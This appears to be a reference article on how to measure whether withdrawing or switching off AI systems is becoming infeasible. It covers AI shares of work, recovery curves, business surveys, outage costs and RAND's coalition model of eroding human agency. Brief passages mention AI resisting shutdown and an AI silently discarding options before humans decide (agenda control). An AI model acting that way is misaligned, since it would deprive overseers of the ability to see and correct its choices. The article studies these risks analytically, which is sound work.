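# Indicators that switching off AI systems is becoming infeasible

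## What it means for switching off AI to become infeasible

Organisations that rely on an AI system may have to stop using it because the model turns out to be unsafe, a regulator forbids it, or its supplier fails. Once a service has lost the staff or older software it would need to run without AI, switching off the AI also shuts down the service. Researchers and regulators have proposed various quantities to measure over time as indicators of whether withdrawal is getting harder, but they disagree about which quantity matters.

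*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm that checks its payments with a rules engine, a program that applies a fixed list of conditions to every transaction. The firm replaces the engine with a machine-learning model and later scraps the old rules. It can still switch the model off, but it would then have no way to check payments, and the payments service would stop too. If the firm had kept the old rules in working order, it could switch the model off and keep the service running with a cruder check.

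Stopping an AI system requires three abilities. An operator has the technical ability if the system halts on command, the legal ability if somebody has the authority to give the command, and the practical ability if the service can continue after the halt, perhaps at a lower level. The bank has the technical and legal abilities but has lost the practical one.

The technical ability to switch a system off gets most of the attention. The EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure in high-risk systems, and theorists have long asked whether a capable system would resist shutdown. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a button resolves little until the law also specifies who may press it and on what evidence. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company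 that develops the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and finished restoring them only on 1 July.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. The paper asks whether delegation to AI stays "reversible in practice". Its argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so the indicators try to supply some.

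### Which withdrawal, and for how long

Withdrawal means taking AI out of use in a task or service, temporarily or permanently. In a provider exit, an organisation replaces one supplier's model with another's. In a full withdrawal, people or simpler software take over the work. A bank that can choose among five vendors of monitoring models can easily change provider, but it may be unable to do the monitoring without AI. Changing provider would be hard for a call centre with only one available AI vendor, even if it has enough trained staff to handle the calls without AI.

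Shelby's classification comes close to this distinction. An AI component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort. It is degradable if the service could revert to people or a rules engine within its impact tolerance, which is the longest or most severe disruption the institution has decided in advance to accept. It is irreducible if the service has no viable way to continue when the AI is unavailable. But Shelby puts critical substitutable and critical degradable components in the same tier and treats them alike. That is reasonable for a bank worried about one supplier collapsing, but anyone asking whether payments could run for a year with no AI at all most needs to separate these two cases.

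The length of a shutdown matters as much as its kind. A call centre can get through an afternoon without its AI by asking staff to stay late, but it cannot do that for a year. A bank may be unable to check payments tomorrow morning without its model, but given some months its programmers might write a new set of rules that would let it do without the model indefinitely. An indicator that is accurate for an outage lasting hours can therefore be badly wrong for one lasting years.

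### How the loss adds up

A simple formula shows what the various indicators are trying to capture. Let w be the value that a service produces in a day. Let a be its AI share, the fraction of its output or decisions that passes through an AI system. Let r(t) be the recovery curve, the fraction of the lost output that the service has restored by day t after withdrawal. The loss over T days is then

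loss = w × a × Σ (1 − r(t)), summed over days 1 to T.

If a service worth $10 million a day has an AI share of 0.4, withdrawing the AI initially removes $4 million a day. If the service then recovers in a straight line over 30 days, it loses an average of $2 million a day, or about $60 million in total. If recovery takes 180 days, the total is about $360 million. A service of the same value with half the AI share and a 180-day recovery would lose about $180 million, three times as much as the first service loses with a 30-day recovery, so ranking the two by AI share alone would put them in the wrong order.

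The recovery curve hardly matters over a short pause. In the first three days, the 30-day service loses about $11.4 million and the 180-day service about $11.9 million, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a pause that short.

Engineers have used a similar sum for two decades. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) recounts that Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003 to measure an infrastructure system's loss of resilience as the area of the triangle formed when service quality drops at once and then climbs back. *Network resilience* (2020) gives the general version, with service quality running from 0% to 100%, and a variant that replaces the area with the probability that the initial loss and the recovery time both stay below acceptable limits. That variant is similar to an impact tolerance.

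The 2023 paper itself calls the triangle "rather simplistic". Later models use a trapezoid, which allows for a period at the lowest level of service before recovery begins. For AI, that period could be the expensive part, because a service that must first hire and train people restores nothing while it does so. Thirty days at that level before the 30-day recovery would add $120 million to the $60 million above. Recovery may also be incomplete, and a service that regains only 90% of what it lost would keep losing $400,000 a day for as long as the withdrawal lasts.

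The bank example shows a weakness in the formula. Monitoring may be a small part of the work of moving money, but if every payment has to pass through the model, the AI share of the payments service is 1. Anyone who estimated this share from the hours of labour the model saves would get a far smaller number and a far smaller loss. The term w also leaves out the damage to other businesses that were waiting for the payments.

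### Bainbridge and Collingridge

The recovery curve can get worse for years without anyone noticing. The classic explanation comes from an industrial psychology paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which examined plants where automatic controls run a process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator brings the output to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. The skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. Operators also have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

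Bainbridge's remark about generations matters most for measurement. The people monitoring automated plants at the time had previously run such plants by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. If she was right, a plant's present staff can pass every test and the plant can still lose the ability to run without automation when they retire. She suggested that operators spend part of each shift in hands-on control, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She added that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may need the largest spending on training. Her short paper draws on earlier studies of process control and doesn't estimate how quickly the ability disappears. She did note that the problem is absent where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, because shutdown can be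 automatic, but this is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control", which Croy (1996) quotes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge's example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on the air. Change becomes harder through entrenchment, as other technologies develop around the first one, so that changing it means changing them too. Croy restates the dilemma as a formal argument in which early control is "not possible" and late control is "not feasible".

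Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace how he made ease of correction observable. He defined a "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and listed signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to cases including nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. The present indicators derive partly from these signs, but the signs would probably not have identified the bank, which became inflexible when it threw away its old rules. A model that a firm rents over the internet needs little capital and can be put in place quickly.

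Croy objects that nobody can estimate in advance what it will cost to correct a technology. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for exhaust fumes, and without such estimates a developer cannot decide how much flexibility to pay for. Collingridge held that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without forecasting what will go wrong. Each seems partly right about switching off AI. A bank can find out how long it would take to run payments without its model, whatever the reason for switching it off. But how much it should spend to keep that time short depends on how likely and how serious the possible reasons are, and recovery time measures neither.

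### Five views, and the doubters

Proposed indicators fall into five groups, each measuring a different part of the formula. Some measure a, the AI share, by counting how much work runs through AI. Others estimate the cost of an outage as w × a, the daily loss, sometimes extended over the first days of the recovery curve.

One view, centred on people and skills, is that the recovery curve under full withdrawal matters most. It is assessed by how many workers could still do the job and how well they do it without AI (their unaided performance). The most alarming work of this kind, *The enrichment paradox* (2026), presents a mathematical model in which a society that delegates a capability for a decade needs centuries of AI-free practice to regain it. That figure follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed so slow a recovery. Financial regulators tend to count providers instead,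 because the number of realistic alternatives governs how fast a service recovers when a provider exits. Shelby notes that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named concentration among AI suppliers as a possible systemic risk in April 2025. A third view is that institutions should test their ability to recover through reversion drills, planned exercises in which a service runs for a time without its AI. A drill measures the beginning of the recovery curve directly, and it can expose a fictional fallback, which exists in documents but lacks the staff, skill or equipment to work.

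Sceptics doubt that any of this measures infeasibility, because somebody could still decide to bear a large loss, and people disagree about how large a loss is too large. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes one way to define infeasibility, a "reversibility threshold" past which rebuilding human expertise would take investments so large and prolonged that institutions would rationally decline to make them, even though restoration would still be physically possible. But the paper gives no value for the threshold and leaves finding one as a research question. It also makes the threshold depend on how fast AI improves, so the threshold would move while people were trying to measure their distance from it.

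### What a good indicator has to do

An indicator has to pass four tests, and the obvious candidates fail at least one. One test is whether it tracks the ability to withdraw AI rather than just its use. Shelby describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre as backup. If the firm cuts back the contact centre to save money, the share of first questions answered by AI stays the same, but full withdrawal becomes much harder.

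An indicator should also change early, while there is time to act. The retirements Bainbridge describes make this difficult, because the average skill of the workforce can stay steady until the veterans leave. But the number of newcomers who ever do the job by hand may fall years earlier.

Somebody must be able to collect the data for an indicator repeatedly, and from enough organisations to compare them. An organisation that logs its AI use can calculate its AI share fairly cheaply. Direct evidence on the recovery curve comes from real withdrawals of AI and from drills. Drills cost money and disturb the service, and a short drill covers only the first days, when fast and slow recoveries look alike.

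Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. If a regulator scores firms on their fallback plans, firms can raise their scores by writing better plans. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a worse version, "legitimacy laundering", in a speculative scenario set around 2049. Institutions in that scenario use formal channels for contesting AI decisions to justify delegating still more to AI, even though almost no challenge succeeds. Drills can also be gamed if the date is announced in advance, because managers can bring in extra staff for the day.

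## Counting how much runs through AI

Switching off an AI system can directly interrupt only the work that passes through it. If AI handles 5% of a hospital's appointment bookings, switching it off stops at most 5% of them, however poor the fallback is. In the loss formula, the AI share therefore limits how much a service can lose in a day. This is the main argument for tracking the AI share of critical services and consequential decisions first.

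Share is also the easiest part of the formula to observe, because a statistical agency can ask thousands of firms about AI every fortnight and track the trend. Firms have become fairly good at predicting that trend. TechInformed describes a working paper in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the AI use that firms expected with what they reported six months later. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

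Most published figures, however, count the firms that use any AI, so they are not AI shares in this sense. A firm that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its whole warehouse through a model.

### Business surveys

The longest regular count comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into groups of about 200,000 and questions a different group every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 20,000 firms answered each round at the end of 2025. Each firm reports whether it used AI in the previous two weeks. For the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% of businesses with employees reported using it, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. Both percentages come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running compilation of the Census data by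 the consultancy Kent Applied.

The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was about production rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails. The new wording covers AI in any business function. Reported use was 7.5 percentage points (159%) higher in manufacturing and 10.6 points higher in professional services in the new series than in the old one, but these differences should not be read as growth in AI use.

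The second change came in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that an executive order had led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The national figure barely changed, from 24.6% in the last round under the old name to 24.2% in the first under the new one. The figure for health care and social assistance fell by three points, but it had fallen by the same amount between two rounds in early 2026, when the wording stayed the same, so the new name may not have caused the drop.

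The choice of denominator can change the result even more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights each firm in the bureau's survey by its number of employees. Allen compares the survey with two others, one of individual workers and one of senior executives. All the figures below are for the United States between November 2025 and January 2026.

| What the researchers counted | Result | Reported by |
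|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same measure, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who used it for work every day of the previous week | 12% | Allen |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | 78% | Allen |

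Firm size explains part of the spread. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers and use AI the most. Allen thinks such differences in who was sampled, and in what unit, matter most. But weighting the Census survey by employment raises its figure only from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Some of the remaining gap may come from other causes Allen mentions. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI, and Census respondents may still assume the survey covers only substantial uses.

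As an upper limit on what withdrawing AI could disrupt, 78% is the safest of these numbers but also the least informative, because much of the use behind it is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Among US firms that use AI, 57% use it in three business functions or fewer.

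In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and asked more directly how deeply their businesses used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are not typical, and they judged for themselves whether AI was "fully integrated". Even so, the 18% figure is a better guide than the 86% figure to how disruptive withdrawing AI would be.

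### Counts by regulators, governments and developers

Financial regulators in the UK count AI systems as well as firms. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Most of the detailed findings come from only the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire.

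A count of firms doesn't show how many AI systems each one runs. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the ten respondents with the most weight in the results accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. A small insurer and a large bank each count once toward the 86%, though switching off the bank's systems would probably affect far more people.

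The survey also gives some idea of how much authority firms have given AI. About 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommend an action that a person then approves and carries out. Even including planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

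None of these figures gives the fraction of decisions that AI makes. The 2024 survey came nearest. It found that 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making (Financial Reporter, *75% of financial services firms using AI*). But that percentage gives a use case that settles ten complaints a month the same weight as one that screens millions of card payments. Government inventories have the same weakness. An entry in the lists of AI uses that US federal agencies publish may be a chatbot for a few staff or a system that sorts a whole country's benefit claims.

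AI developers can measure output because they have complete records of their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

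Both are much closer to a true AI share than any survey of firms. But Anthropic is counting its use of its own product, and it used its own models to judge which work Claude led. A firm that builds AI also wouldn't be a good guide to how much runs through AI at a water company.

### Health, transport, power and water

The counts give little detail about the services whose interruption would do the most harm. In the Census survey, 25.3% of businesses in health care and social assistance, a category that includes child care, reported using AI in the fortnight to 1 November 2026. Kent Applied notes that, within this category, nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. The survey figure also doesn't distinguish a clinic where AI writes up the doctor's notes from a hospital where AI decides who is seen first, since both would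 answer yes.

The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* presents Census data in which transport, like agriculture and construction, is among the sectors where the smallest share of businesses use AI. This is only partly reassuring, because a sector of mostly small hauliers can have a low rate even if its few large railways and airlines depend heavily on AI.

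Nobody appears to publish the share of electricity supplied, water treated, patients diagnosed or journeys scheduled with AI in the process. This is a problem for the view that share should come first. Its supporters can reply that these shares could be counted if, for example, a regulator required a grid operator to report what fraction of its dispatch decisions passed through a model. But at present share is easy to count mainly for firms and software, where withdrawing AI may matter less.

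### Counting decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for counting decisions. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. If AI gradually replaces that work, people could lose influence over these institutions even if no AI system seizes control. Output and incomes might look healthy throughout, so the usual economic statistics would show little sign of this loss of influence.

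They therefore want new statistics for the economy, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and an AI share of GDP separate from the shares of labour and capital. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in legal processes and policymaking. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content people still create.

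Kulveit and colleagues give no values for these measures, and some would be hard to collect. Suppose a model recommends closing a factory and the board approves the closure after ten minutes. Whether AI "primarily" made that decision depends on what the board would have done if the model had recommended something else, which the meeting's minutes may not record.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make the idea exact in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research institute RAND. Their model builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. In the model, a coalition is a set of members of the group making a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

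A bank's lending committee might have five people who decide by majority. Any three of them can settle a loan, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, all human. If the bank then gives a vote to each of two AI systems, a change that Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, settling a loan takes four of the seven voters. The number of minimal coalitions rises to 35. Only five of these are all human, but all 35 still include at least two people.

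Next the bank moves four of the five people to other jobs. Moon and Boudreaux call this human disenfranchisement. Three voters remain, and any two of them can decide on a loan, so the two AI systems can now approve or refuse a loan whatever the remaining person thinks.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Membership is the most informative measure in this example. The size of a minimal coalition rises from three to four and then falls to two, so someone tracking only size might have thought at the halfway point that power was spreading.

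A third route is agenda control, in which an AI system with no vote might sort the applications and discard some before the committee meets. Five people would still vote and any three would still decide, so a count based on the committee's votes would not change. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the options the AI had left out. To detect it, somebody would have to record the discarded applications and check a sample of them.

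In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The bank would reach this state if its two AI systems together could settle every question and no group missing either one could settle any. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a firm whose owner decides everything alone would also meet it. Distance from the end state therefore means little unless one also knows who is in the coalition.

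Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over. These simpler measures need only ordinary records, but the override rate is ambiguous. If overrides fall from 10% of cases to 1%, the AI may have improved, or people may have stopped checking it.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend monitoring the makeup of decisive coalitions over time and setting minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which the coalition counts do not measure. Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be irreversible. Two of them, lost expertise and the cost of removing AI from many institutions at once, are more about whether humans could resume making decisions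 than about who holds the votes. RAND is developing "agency audits" to estimate how each new model would affect human decision-making.

### AI that the counts miss or mix together

A share sets an upper limit on disruption only if the count includes all the AI in use, and AI inside purchased products is easy to overlook. A vendor may add a model to accounting software that a firm has already bought, and the person who fills in the survey may not know. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 54% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey used AI features built into existing software, but that figure includes only the owners who had noticed them. Employees also use AI on their own initiative. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of the firms in the Census supplement, including some firms that had not adopted it.

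AI that a supplier uses is harder to count. If a water company pays a contractor to schedule its repairs and the contractor uses a model to do so, the water company can truthfully report an AI share of zero and still be unable to schedule repairs if the contractor loses the model. *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises financial firms to map their exposure to AI through service providers as well as their own use.

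The counts also group very different technologies together as AI. Until October 2026, the Census Bureau's examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition as well as virtual agents. An electricity company that has forecast demand with the same statistical software for fifteen years could report using AI, and so could one that put an agent in charge of buying its fuel last month. An order to stop using large language models, which underlie chatbots and most new agents, might halt the second company's fuel purchasing without affecting the first company.

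The executive survey in Allen reports the use of any kind of AI separately from the use of language models. It found that 78% of workers are at firms that use some kind of AI, and about 54% are at firms that use language models. A count that doesn't separate them can stay level while a service replaces AI software it controls with a language model it rents.

### Heavy use and lost ability

Some people who want to measure disempowerment object to adoption counts altogether, because people can use AI heavily without losing power. Programmers who write all their code with AI may just be getting more done, which many would call a gain. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and one of their open research questions is how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

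The objection applies to withdrawal too. Imagine two benefits offices that each decide 1,000 claims a day. AI decides 600 of them, so both offices have an AI share of 0.6. In the first office, staff still decide a batch of claims by hand every month, and enough trained people work in other departments to take over within five days. The second office let its spare caseworkers go and stopped updating the manual, so it would need 90 days to hire and train replacements.

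If both offices lose their AI and restore nothing until the replacements are ready, the first builds up a backlog of 3,000 claims and the second a backlog of 54,000. Their AI shares were identical, and the coalition measures would not have distinguished them either, because in both offices AI decided 600 claims a day without a person and people decided the other 400.

One proposal is to supplement adoption counts with evidence about what the use means, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job or sector. An interviewer could ask the caseworkers when they last decided a claim by hand, or whether they ever reject what the AI proposes. The answers would probably distinguish the two offices within a day. They would also help identify rubber-stamping, where a person formally approves every decision but no longer examines any.

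Interviews take longer than a survey question and are harder to compare across thousands of organisations. People may also overstate how well they would manage without AI. A regulator could reasonably use the share of work that runs through AI to decide which organisations to interview first, provided it did not rely on a low figure from a firm that had never checked whether its suppliers use AI.

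## Pricing what an outage would cost

Pricing an outage means estimating what people and firms would lose, in money or in harm converted to money, if AI stopped for an hour, a week or a year. The price would differ between the two benefits offices that had the same AI share, because an outage would leave far more people waiting for their money at the office without spare caseworkers.

Decision-makers also have to weigh the cost of an outage. A minister deciding whether to order an unsafe model off has to compare the harm it may do with the harm of losing it, and an AI share of 0.6 measures neither. Pricing outages also lets a government compare losses at a farm, a port and an ambulance service, which would help it decide where to put a backup if it can afford only one. How large a loss a society would accept is a separate question.

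### Adding up losses sector by sector

Governments have commissioned detailed estimates of what it would cost to lose satellite navigation, the signals from GPS and similar systems that give phones, ships and telephone networks their position and the exact time. Economists list the uses of the signals, then work out how long each use could continue on its own backup, such as an accurate clock, and what people would switch to after that. They then price the extra time, staff, fuel or accidents and add up the total.

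*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. The estimate drew on the knowledge of nearly 200 experts. The US Department of Commerce chose a 30-day outage, and the economists assumed that the Russian, European and Chinese navigation systems would fail too. An outage of several weeks in April and May could cost up to 50% more because many farmers plant with GPS-guided machinery. Defense News' *30-day GPS outage could cost US industry $45B* gives the 30-day total as up to $35 billion, or $45 billion in the planting season.

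In a report for the UK Space Agency, the consultancy London Economics estimated that losing satellite navigation (GNSS) would cost the UK £1.42 billion over 24 hours and £7.64 billion over seven days (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023, *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*). The consultancy assumed a typical week in 2019 in which every signal vanished at once and returned in full at the end, and all existing backups worked as planned.

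Flytkjær and Sabri's estimate for finance shows that the cost of an outage can differ greatly from what a count of use would suggest. Stock exchanges and banks need exact time to stamp their transactions, and many get it from satellites. Flytkjær and Sabri estimated no loss, however, because these institutions' own clocks can keep good time for more than a week without a signal. They estimated a loss of £1.3 billion at ports, where automatic cranes would stop and nothing could replace them.

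Estimates of what an outage would cost include harm to people by putting a price on lives. In 2018, rescuers using signals from aircraft emergency beacons saved nine people in incidents with a UK connection. Flytkjær and Sabri valued this at £15.3 million, or £1.7 million a person, and attributed a fifth of it to satellite navigation. Readers who disagree with £1.7 million can substitute another figure, but combining the effects on ambulances and farms in one total requires some price on a life.

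A useful indicator must also be repeatable, and London Economics has now made its estimate twice. In 2017 it estimated that a five-day satellite navigation outage would cost £5.15 billion. Scaled to seven days, that is £7.2 billion, so the later seven-day estimate is only about 6% higher. Wider use of satellite navigation added £1.17 billion to the loss, but better backups, which a count of users would have missed, reduced it by almost exactly as much.

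Anyone building a similar model for AI would need to know what each hospital, port and bank uses it for, which the adoption surveys don't record. They would also have to specify which AI systems stop. A single solar storm could disable all the navigation satellites at once, but AI comes from competing firms, so they would need separate estimates for losing one provider and for losing all of them.

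### Asking people what they would need to be paid

Economists can also ask people directly, without listing uses. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 US users of AI chatbots in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a payment. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500.

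More people accept as the payment rises, and the economists fitted a curve to the answers:

probability of accepting = Λ(α + β ln p).

Here p is the payment, α and β are numbers chosen to fit the answers, and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The median valuation is the payment that half of users would accept, which is exp(−α/β). The economists calculate the mean as the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each payment from zero to $500.

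The mean was $124.50 a month and the median about $11.40. Multiplying the mean by 115 million adult users and by 12 months gives $172 billion a year. The gap between the mean and the median matters for anyone planning a withdrawal, because half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11.40 or less, while 12% refused even $500. The calculation stops at $500, so it probably understates how much those users would lose.

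The total depends heavily on the number of users. In earlier remarks, Collis multiplied $98 a month by 82.3 million users to get $97 billion for 2024. The 2026 paper applies the same $98 to 98.8 million users in July 2025 and gets $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate over time, gives $183 billion for July 2026. The average user's valuation has fallen slightly since March, so all the growth since then came from new users.

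The survey is cheap to repeat, and it asks respondents to give up every chatbot, not just one. But respondents price only their own loss. An office worker might give up chatbots for $20 without considering what the employer would lose, and a patient might not know that the hospital uses AI. Answers to hypothetical questions can also differ from what people would do with real money.

Some evidence suggests that the reluctance is real. While running an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that significantly more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably makes its estimate of the speed-up too low. Any study that requires people to give up AI could underestimate its benefit in the same way, because those who would lose most may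 stay away.

### Watching what people do when AI fails

Unplanned outages let researchers study the loss of AI without asking hypothetical questions. Share prices don't cause ChatGPT's servers to fail, so researchers can compare trading during an outage with trading at ordinary times and attribute much of the difference to the missing AI. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) made this comparison in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* and found a significant fall in trading volume. SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin teach, puts the fall at about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The effect was stronger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news.

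Small investors also seem to rely on ChatGPT. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that compared their trades with the sentiment an AI model detected about each company. Their trades began to follow that sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT was released, and stopped following it during outages. More recent work covers more outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examines 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, and *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte) describes a March 2026 paper that adds outages of Claude and Gemini.

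None of this gives the cost of an outage in dollars. An investor who can't trade at eleven o'clock may trade at two, losing only time. Some of the missing trades may have been harmful, since He argues that AI leads small investors to move as a herd, creating a new risk for the whole market. But Cheng and colleagues found that trading with AI makes share prices more informative in the long run. To convert a 6% fall in volume into dollars, someone would first have to decide which of these effects matters more.

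Nobody seems to have published a similar study of software output during unplanned outages. The closest is Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied programmers during Italy's deliberate ban on ChatGPT. Counting the code that programmers fail to write would probably exaggerate the loss. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that successive AI tools had together raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%. An outage could therefore reduce commits sharply but finished software much less.

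### The failures of September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, failed at overlapping times. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it was unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI applied a fix about 35 minutes after a routing error began, but it later recorded more errors. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* puts the overlapping disruption at two to three hours.

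The outages affected people who had no contract with any of the three companies. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* says that Cursor, a coding tool that runs on several companies' models, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude. The 340,000 reports in the headline are user complaints about ChatGPT to the tracking site Downdetector, the most in over a year. Many affected users would not have complained, so the number is a poor measure of how many people lost the service. SpaceXAI traced its failure to a data centre in Memphis, but the companies identified no common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the timing was a coincidence or the result of an unnoticed dependency.

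Neither Xinhua nor ITPro estimates the cost, but the survey of chatbot users allows a crude estimate. A valuation of $124.50 a month is about 17 cents an hour, so three hours without any chatbot would have cost 115 million US users about 51 cents each, or about $59 million in total. But many of them had no use for a chatbot that morning, and users could have switched to Google's Gemini, which had only limited trouble. A programmer whose AI stopped halfway through a job may have lost far more than 51 cents, and the total leaves out employers' losses.

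An outage of a few hours may still cost firms only a modest amount. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that AI usually speeds up an application rather than forming a core part of it. He also recommended checking the output of AI systems for a while after they come back, which would add to the cost after the outage ends.

Since then, several large failures have hit other kinds of system. In the Hindustan Times, Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, lists disruptions to Microsoft's email and Teams services on 12 November, US air traffic the next day and Apple's cloud services on 17 November. Microsoft's early explanation was a combination of a software bug, extra traffic and a shortage of working servers, and Venkatesan thinks the company could probably have managed any one of these problems alone. Flytkjær and Sabri treat the loss of satellite signals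 as a standalone event. A model that treated an AI outage the same way would leave out the days when the AI and its backup fail together.

### Why a year is not 8,760 hours

Most observable AI outages last hours, whereas a full withdrawal might last a year. Multiplying the hourly loss by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, is therefore an unreliable way to estimate what a withdrawal would cost.

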